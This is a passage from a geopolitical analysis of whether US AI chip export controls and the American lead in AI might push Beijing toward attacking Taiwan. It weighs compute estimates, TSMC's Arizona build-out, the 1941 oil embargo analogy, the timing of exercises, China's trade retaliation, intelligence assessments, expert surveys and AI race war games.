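None of this rules out private fears. A government considering an attack on Taiwan to stop American AI would not publish its reasons, and calls for cooperation also serve China's interest in getting the controls lifted. The texts are better evidence that Beijing takes the technology seriously than that it is not considering force.

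### Whether Beijing thinks it is losing

Chinese commentary in 2026 was often confident. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理*, published by a Beijing reading society in September 2026, says that China's gap with the United States in frontier AI keeps narrowing. Zhou notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 189 models in one independent comparison, ahead of one of Anthropic's Claude models. Zhou also reports a common view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on AI computing. Someone who believed that would see less reason to fight over chips.

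This confidence may not last. By November Chinese companies were warning of delays. If China's lag in AI grew from about seven months to several years, Beijing could more easily see it as permanent.

China can also try to keep up without going to war. Its companies already train models on the outputs of American ones, and its spies could try to steal the American models. Hendrycks and colleagues think securing American AI companies against a rival superpower would take years of extreme effort and drive away many of their researchers. If China can copy the leading models, it may still remain behind, but it has less reason to think the race is lost. Beijing's reluctance to let in licensed H200s also suggests it was not desperate for computing power.

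Chinese AI companies might persuade the leadership to worry more about falling behind in AI. jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That could change quickly. Zhipu already wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

### What an attack would do to American AI

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if China invaded Taiwan, AI in the West would suffer "much more" than AI in China. The West gets its best AI chips only from Taiwan, while China is spending heavily on its own factories. They think an invasion could reverse the West's advantage in chips and might even give China a decisive lead in AI.

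They are probably right about new chips. Nvidia's supply would almost stop, while Huawei could keep getting chips as long as SMIC's foreign machines kept working. But AI companies also have the chips they already bought. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Nvidia was expected to make another 23 million in 2026. If China lost the roughly one million it rents abroad, it would have about 3.6 million left by the Institute for Progress's estimate, while the rest of the world would have nearly 40 million.

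Chinese companies are making about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year. At that rate, they would need more than 30 years to close the gap, and even at ten times that rate, they would need more than three. These estimates leave out chips that wear out, and not every chip outside China is available to American companies. Still, an attack would mostly stop the American lead in computing power from growing, and China would need years of much higher production to overtake the United States.

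Beijing would also face a timing problem. The best evidence that American AI was about to become decisive would be very powerful American systems, but by the time those existed, the chips running them would already be in American data centres. To prevent those systems from being built, China would have to attack years earlier, when it had much less evidence of the danger.

If Beijing only wanted to slow American AI, it could try something less risky than attacking Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to threaten one another's AI projects with sabotage, from cyberattacks that spoil training runs to physical attacks on data centres. China can also restrict exports of rare earths, as it did in 2025. A physical attack on a US data centre could also start a war, but a covert cyberattack would be far less likely to.

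Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect Beijing to see a chance to take Taiwan and level the AI race at the same time. On that view, AI is an extra reason for a war that Beijing already had political reasons to want. This is the most plausible version of their argument. AI could affect when China attacks, but it is unlikely to be the main reason.

### TSMC in Arizona

Beijing's case for striking early depends on how soon the United States could manage without Taiwan's chip factories. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, for ten chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026).

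| Part of the site | Progress |
|---|---|
| First factory | Mass production since late 2024, on a 4-nanometre process |
| Second factory | Machines being installed; mass production of 3-nanometre chips due from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third factory | Machines due to start arriving in September 2027 |
| Fourth factory | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth phase | Ground broken on December 4, 2026, with Trump attending |

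TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October that the company's second Arizona factory was slightly ahead of schedule (聯合新聞網, *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*). The first is already contributing to profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). But TSMC has given no timetable for the latest $100 billion of the plan and says the pace will depend on demand (TechSpot, *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*, 2026).

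Most of TSMC's production will stay in Taiwan for years. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which draws on a Taiwanese newspaper, says that factories outside Taiwan could have about 20% of the company's capacity by 2028. The United States could have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below by 2030.

Packaging is a more immediate weakness. Finished wafers from Arizona must still go to Taiwan for packaging and testing until American plants open in 2028 or 2029, according to Business News This Week's *The Missing Link in America's Semiconductor Revival Is Advanced Chip Packaging*. Before then, an attack on Taiwan would cut off even the AI chips whose wafers are made in Arizona. In June 2026, TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging company, announced a ten-year agreement to expand packaging in the state.

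Once the Arizona plants open, Beijing would gain much less by attacking Taiwan, even though Taiwan would still make most of the chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Huawei about one million. If Arizona could supply just a tenth of Nvidia's total, American companies would still get about ten times as much new computing power as Huawei could make. The figure could be lower, because production would also depend on memory from South Korea and engineering support that now comes from Taiwan. But Beijing's best opportunity to deny chips to the United States may close around 2029, before the United States is close to independent of Taiwan.

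Waiting also has advantages for Beijing. Its chip factories are improving and, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note, its military build-up has been shifting the balance around Taiwan in its favour. In the formula, better American AI lowers p₂, while a stronger Chinese military raises it. If the military effect is larger, China's chance of winning improves with time, and Beijing has no preventive reason to attack now.

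### The comparison with the 1941 oil embargo

People who fear that chip controls could lead to war often compare them with the American oil embargo on Japan. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made the comparison in *Could Donald Trump's War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?* (The National Interest, 2020), after Washington cut Huawei off from advanced chips. The investor Ray Dalio told a conference in October 2023 that "Chips is like oil back then", according to *Ray Dalio warns Biden's chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil sanctions* (Pringle, 2023). But Allison thought a war over chips was possible but unlikely, and Dalio said that neither country wanted to fight.

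Japan spent much of the 1930s invading China. Washington responded by restricting exports of scrap iron and aviation fuel, then other metals, and on August 1, 1941, it announced an embargo on oil. About 80% of Japan's oil came from the United States. Japanese leaders thought they had to either let the restrictions slowly cripple the country or take an enormous gamble, and four months later they attacked Pearl Harbor.

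In an interview in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the historian Michael Barnhart, who wrote a book on Japan's search for economic security, explains that the Japanese army blamed Germany's defeat in the First World War on its dependence on imported materials. Japan was even more dependent, so the army set out to conquer territory that had those materials. The war in China then used up Japan's resources and turned the United States against it. Japan had therefore already chosen conquest as its route to self-sufficiency when the embargo came, whereas China has mainly tried to build its own chip industry.

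Barnhart also describes how State Department officials were confident that Japan would never risk a war so disastrous for its economy. The war was disastrous, but Japan chose to fight anyway. American officials could misjudge China in the same way over Taiwan. A war would harm China far more than any chips it gained could help it, but that will deter Chinese leaders only if they believe it and think they have a tolerable alternative.

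The US oil embargo on Japan in 1941 is a poor guide to how Beijing might respond to chip restrictions, because chips differ from oil. Japan's ships and aircraft burned fuel every day, so its leaders could estimate when the reserves would run out, but an AI chip can do the same work next year as this year. Japan's armed forces could not operate without oil, while most Chinese weapons use mature chips, which China makes itself. China can also get AI computing power by importing chips, renting them abroad and making its own. Japan had no comparable substitute for American oil. Finally, Japan could hope to use the oilfields it captured in Southeast Asia, but if China seized Taiwan's chip factories, they would probably stop working without foreign support.

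In *The U.S.-China War of 2025 Could Begin over Trade and Tariffs* (19FortyFive), Andrew Latham accepts that China is richer and better connected to the world economy than Japan was. He thinks the comparison still holds because Chinese leaders could come to see a slow loss of technology as a threat to the regime. Chips that still work can become less useful relative to a rival's if the rival keeps buying better ones. But the decline would be gradual, with no date by which Chinese leaders had to act. China's computing power is also growing, though more slowly than America's.

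### Whether Washington could ease the pressure

Copeland's theory is somewhat reassuring because Beijing's expectations depend partly on American policy, and Washington could relax the controls if they seemed to be pushing China towards war. It has relaxed them before, most recently by allowing sales of the H200. Even the November 2026 rule lets BIS approve rentals of computing power case by case.

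But that rule also makes the reassurance harder to believe. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) calls the rule the Trump administration's most significant effort so far to regulate AI exports. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi, and it also restricts rented chips, which are among the main reasons China's position is so much better than Japan's was. Congress could make the controls harder to reverse by passing the bills attached to the defence budget, since a president can change a BIS policy more easily than a statute.

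The commitment problem affects any deal, because Washington cannot guarantee that the next president will keep selling chips, and Beijing cannot guarantee that it will leave Taiwan alone once it has them. Copeland accepts that open trade can also help a rival become more dangerous. Selling older chips in limited numbers would reduce that risk but do less to convince Beijing that it can catch up.

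Beijing will soon have a better idea of how strict the new policy is, because the deadline for licensing existing data centres falls in February 2027. If BIS approves most of the applications, China will keep much of its access to Nvidia's best chips. If it rejects most of them, Chinese companies will have to rely more on smuggling and Huawei, and people in Beijing who say Washington wants to keep China permanently behind will have a stronger case.

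## What Beijing's conduct, intelligence assessments and war games show

If Chinese leaders were very worried about losing Taiwan's chips or about American AI, their behaviour should show some sign of it. So far they have responded to chip restrictions mainly with economic measures, and their large exercises around Taiwan have followed political events. American officials and outside experts also explain China's plans for the island mostly without mentioning chips.

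### Exercises around Taiwan

China held six major rounds of exercises around Taiwan between August 2022 and December 2025, according to Dawn's *China launches war games around Taiwan as island vows to defend democracy*.

| Exercise | Political event shortly before | Latest major chip restriction |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei | The first broad controls came two months later |
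| April 2023 | Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met Pelosi's successor in California | Six months earlier |
| May 2024 | Lai Ching-te took office as Taiwan's president | Seven months earlier |
| October 2024 | Lai gave a National Day speech about sovereignty | A year earlier |
| April 2025 | Lai called China a "foreign hostile force" | Over two months earlier |
| December 2025 | Washington announced $11.1 billion of arms sales to Taiwan | Three months earlier |

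Whenever one of the six exercises followed a major chip rule, a political event came in between. The last exercise, Justice Mission 2025, began three weeks after Washington loosened its controls by agreeing to H200 sales. A Chinese military spokesman called it a "serious warning" to Taiwanese separatists and outside forces. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had also angered Beijing by suggesting that an attack on Taiwan could draw in Japan's military. AP's *China Announces It 'Successfully Completed' Taiwan Military Maneuvers* (2026) reports that the Chinese military's closing statement again cited separatism, foreign intervention and sovereignty.

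Two cases are less clear. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS added 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in March 2025, shortly before the April exercise. In December 2024, about a week after a large package of controls on chipmaking tools and memory, Taiwan reported some 90 Chinese navy and coast guard ships in the region, though China announced no exercise. Lai had just stopped in Hawaii and Guam over Beijing's objections, and a deployment that large probably took more than a week to prepare.

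A rough calculation shows how much these dates can prove. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief, or odds of 0.25, that Beijing answers chip rules with exercises. If that were true, an exercise might follow a major rule within a month half the time. If it were false, coincidence might produce one 10% of the time. No announced exercise came within a month of the major restrictions of October 2022, October 2023, December 2024, January 2025 or September 2025, so the new odds are:

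0.25 × (0.5 ÷ 0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.013

That is a probability of about 1%. Counting the December 2024 deployment as a response to the chip rule would raise it to about 11%.

The dates are much weaker evidence about war. The argument that restrictions leave Beijing with less to lose from a war implies that it would hesitate less if another dispute brought it close to attacking, and no dispute since 2022 seems to have gone that far. The argument does not imply that Beijing would hold an exercise, which is a public warning, after each rule.

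Military activity in 2026 doesn't change this picture much. In July China held a two-day live-fire drill near its own coast, a day after Secretary of State Marco Rubio and China's foreign minister discussed Taiwan, according to DCNews' *China face exerciţii militare cu muniţie reală în Strâmtoarea Taiwan*. Chinese forces were then unusually active in the western Pacific in October and November, a surge that began before BIS released its remote-access rule on November 16. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks the surge was probably several overlapping operations, not one coordinated exercise.

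### Beijing's economic replies

Chinese trade measures have followed American chip rules much more closely than the exercises have.

| American step | Chinese step | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First broad chip controls, October 7, 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | Nine weeks |
| Wider chip controls, October 17, 2023 | Export licences for more types of graphite, a battery material | Three days |
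| Tool and memory controls, December 2, 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | One day |
| Entity List extended to subsidiaries, September 29, 2025 | New rare earth controls | Ten days |

Chinese measures that follow American ones within days are hard to attribute entirely to chance. But timing alone does not prove that each was retaliation, and some were probably already in preparation. Beijing had required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023.

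Beijing's strongest leverage has come from rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets, among other things. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) puts China's share at about 69% of world mining, 92% of processing and 93% of magnet production. China's October 2025 rule required foreign companies to get a licence for goods with even trace amounts of Chinese rare earths, including goods that never passed through China. The rule closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, and China had never before claimed such reach over trade between other countries.

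Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later. China suspended its most severe rare earth controls for a year, and Washington suspended the extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries. In an equally direct exchange in July 2025, BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies. China had restricted those magnets that April in response to tariffs, so it could use a restriction from the tariff dispute to win a concession on export controls.

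China's antitrust regulator gives Beijing another way to put pressure on American companies. The Congressional Research Service reports that the regulator has used merger reviews to stop some American chip deals and set conditions on others. Its 2020 conditions for Nvidia require the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. In September 2025 the regulator announced that Nvidia had broken its conditions. A company bound by such conditions may struggle to satisfy both governments, because obeying American export rules can mean treating Chinese customers worse than others.

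Beijing has also turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell. After Nvidia announced in July 2025 that H20 sales would resume, Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip and reportedly barred Chinese companies from buying it, according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025). They also effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China. Beijing has kept spending on Chinese suppliers too. In May 2024 it set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The fund is only partly a response to the US controls, since the first such fund dates from 2014.

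These measures suggest that in disputes over chips, Beijing prefers economic retaliation and self-reliance to military force. Beijing can aim trade measures at particular companies and withdraw them in return for a concession. More than two-thirds of the 79 former officials and China experts whom Lin and colleagues surveyed in December 2025 said China had "played its hand well" with rare earths, while 23% said it had overplayed its hand.

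Powers-Riggs and Bresnick find the same evidence more worrying. They see the rare earth controls as a sign that Beijing is increasingly willing to escalate, and warn that its economic leverage may fade. In the survey, 52% of experts thought China might be able to use its dominance of rare earths for up to five more years, and 30% thought more than ten. If that leverage ran out around 2030, Beijing would have fewer peaceful ways to respond to US chip restrictions. But TSMC's American packaging plants should also be open by then, so an attack on Taiwan would do less to cut off American AI companies' chip supply.

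### What the 2027 goal means

US officials say Xi has told the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to be capable of taking Taiwan by 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding. China has never publicly confirmed the order. Admiral Philip Davidson, then the top US commander in the region, had already drawn Washington's attention to that year in 2021, when he warned that China might act within six years. According to Fox News, this period became known as the "Davidson window".

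Although China has a readiness goal, US intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment of March 18, 2026, that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. The agencies also said that Chinese officials knew a landing would "carry a high risk of failure". The assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of earlier remarks by William Burns, the former CIA director, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026).

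The Pentagon had sounded more alarmed three months earlier. It believed China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 and was refining options to take the island by "brute force", according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The two judgements are compatible because the Pentagon was describing what China's forces are preparing to do, while the intelligence agencies were describing what its leaders plan. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) stresses that the Pentagon found the PLA still progressing towards the 2027 goal despite purges of its leadership.

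By autumn US officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports two main reasons, from current and former officials and a person familiar with their thinking. One is that the anti-corruption campaign has delayed military preparations and left the Central Military Commission, which once had seven members, with only two active ones, including Xi. The other is that Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The same people thought Beijing might consider force more seriously if Lai's party, which champions a separate Taiwanese identity, won a fourth term in a row.

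In the March assessment, the intelligence agencies expected Beijing to consider the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene. They did not list chips among these factors, but discussed them as something a war would disrupt. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly warns in its 2026 report that China is developing the ability to blockade Taiwan without a full invasion, which could interrupt the world's chip supply, according to UDN.

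One passage in the March assessment is more compatible with the chip arguments. The agencies wrote that Beijing threatens force partly because it believes Washington is trying to "use Taiwan to undermine China's rise". Chip controls could strengthen that belief, but so could arms sales.

World Journal's *亞洲協會報告：2027年非北京設定武統台灣期限* describes a December 2026 study by the Asia Society, an American institute, which also concludes that 2027 is not Beijing's deadline for taking Taiwan by force. In the study, David Finkelstein, a retired US Army officer, lists six possible reasons why Beijing has not used force. Beijing may still prefer peaceful unification, believe that time is on its side, or think its present pressure is working. It may also fear the political consequences of losing, doubt the PLA's ability to fight, or expect the United States to intervene. The list does not include the need for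 Taiwan's chips, which counts against the view that the silicon shield has kept the peace. Lyle Morris, a former Pentagon official, adds that China sent dozens of coast guard ships to waters east of Taiwan in summer 2026 to assert legal authority there. Such pressure puts far less of China's chip supply at risk than a war would.

### What experts expect

Experts give more worrying answers in surveys than the intelligence agencies do in their assessments, partly because the surveys cover longer periods. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries, carried out in November and December 2025 for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Seventy per cent agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, though only 21% strongly agreed. The total share agreeing was 65% a year earlier and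 50% the year before that.

That result does not mean that the experts put the chance of an attack at 70%. Someone who thinks an attack is 55% likely could agree with the statement, and so could someone who is certain of it. But even a true 70% chance over ten years could fit with the officials' view that an invasion before 2028 is unlikely. If the risk were the same every year, it would be:

annual risk = 1 − (1 − 0.70)^(1/10) ≈ 11%

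The risk over two years would then be about 21%.

Lin and colleagues asked experts how the risk of a US-China military conflict over Taiwan in the next three years compared with the risk a year earlier. 41% thought it was higher, 24% thought it was lower, and 35% saw no change. Some may have seen a higher risk because they thought China now considered the United States less committed to defending Taiwan, a view 68% of the experts held. Only 13% thought the purges had damaged the PLA enough to stop China from using significant force within two years.

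Neither survey gives chips as a reason for these expectations. That is weak evidence against the chip arguments, because respondents were asked whether a war would happen, not to rank its possible causes.

Both surveys also predate the calmer months of 2026. *The Fragile Stability of Cross-Taiwan Strait Relations* (Thornton and Sparkman, 2026) reports on unofficial talks among experts from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Participants broadly agreed that domestic politics was increasingly driving relations across the strait. Tensions appeared to have eased, but a political change on any side could quickly reverse that.

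### When players race to build advanced AI

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI competition, offers some evidence on whether an AI race could lead to an attack on Taiwan. In each game, players represent four or more governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would radically transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, in which Taiwan often came up.

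Some patterns in the games fit the fear that a country losing the AI race might use force. Players sometimes used force before the end of a game, mostly over Taiwan, where a conflict could affect the supply of chips. When the race split players into national blocs, the losing side often took military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The facilitators say that running the games has made them much more worried about a war over AI.

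But the game's design probably makes winning the AI race matter more to players than it would to real Chinese leaders. The players know that the game is about transformative AI, while Xi has to judge whether it is coming. A player who attacks Taiwan loses no soldiers, does not risk the Communist Party's hold on power, and does not have to weigh 75 years of Chinese claims to the island. The designers also wanted to teach people about catastrophic risks from AI, so they built the game around situations where those risks appear.

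Another weakness is that the findings come from the recollections of three senior facilitators, whom an outside expert questioned in a structured way. People tend to remember a game that ended in war better than one in which little happened.

Some of the results also give reasons to doubt that China would attack. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress in the games but did not stop it, and the facilitators concluded that Taiwan was "not determinative". Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. If Chinese leaders behaved like the players, they would probably try to steal American models long before they considered attacking Taiwan.

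### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Some events in the next few years could help show whether politics, the reduced harm from losing chips, or fear of American AI influences Beijing most. The table shows what each explanation predicts if all else stays the same.

| Event | If politics dominates | If the cost of losing chips matters | If fear of American AI matters |
|---|---|---|---|
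| BIS refuses most licences for overseas data centres in 2027 | Economic retaliation | Little immediate change | More military pressure, even without a dispute over Taiwan's status |
| Taiwan elects a government friendlier to Beijing in 2028 | Pressure falls | Pressure falls, because there are fewer disputes | Pressure continues if American AI pulls ahead |
| Chinese factories replace most Taiwanese chips | Little change | Beijing takes bigger risks in a crisis | Pressure falls |
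| TSMC's American packaging plants open in 2028 or 2029 | Little change | Little change | Pressure rises beforehand, then falls |

The licence deadline of February 17, 2027 may be the most useful early test, because Taiwan has no presidential election that year. In 2028 the elections and the opening of the American packaging plants may fall close together, so either could explain a rise in pressure.

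The content of future exercises could also help show whether Beijing plans to cut off American AI companies. For Justice Mission 2025, Chinese state television said that forces would practise sealing off Taiwan's main ports at Keelung and Kaohsiung. Closing them would threaten the island's fuel and food supplies, but most advanced chips leave by plane. Repeated practice at stopping cargo flights to the United States, while letting other traffic through, would be better evidence of such a plan.
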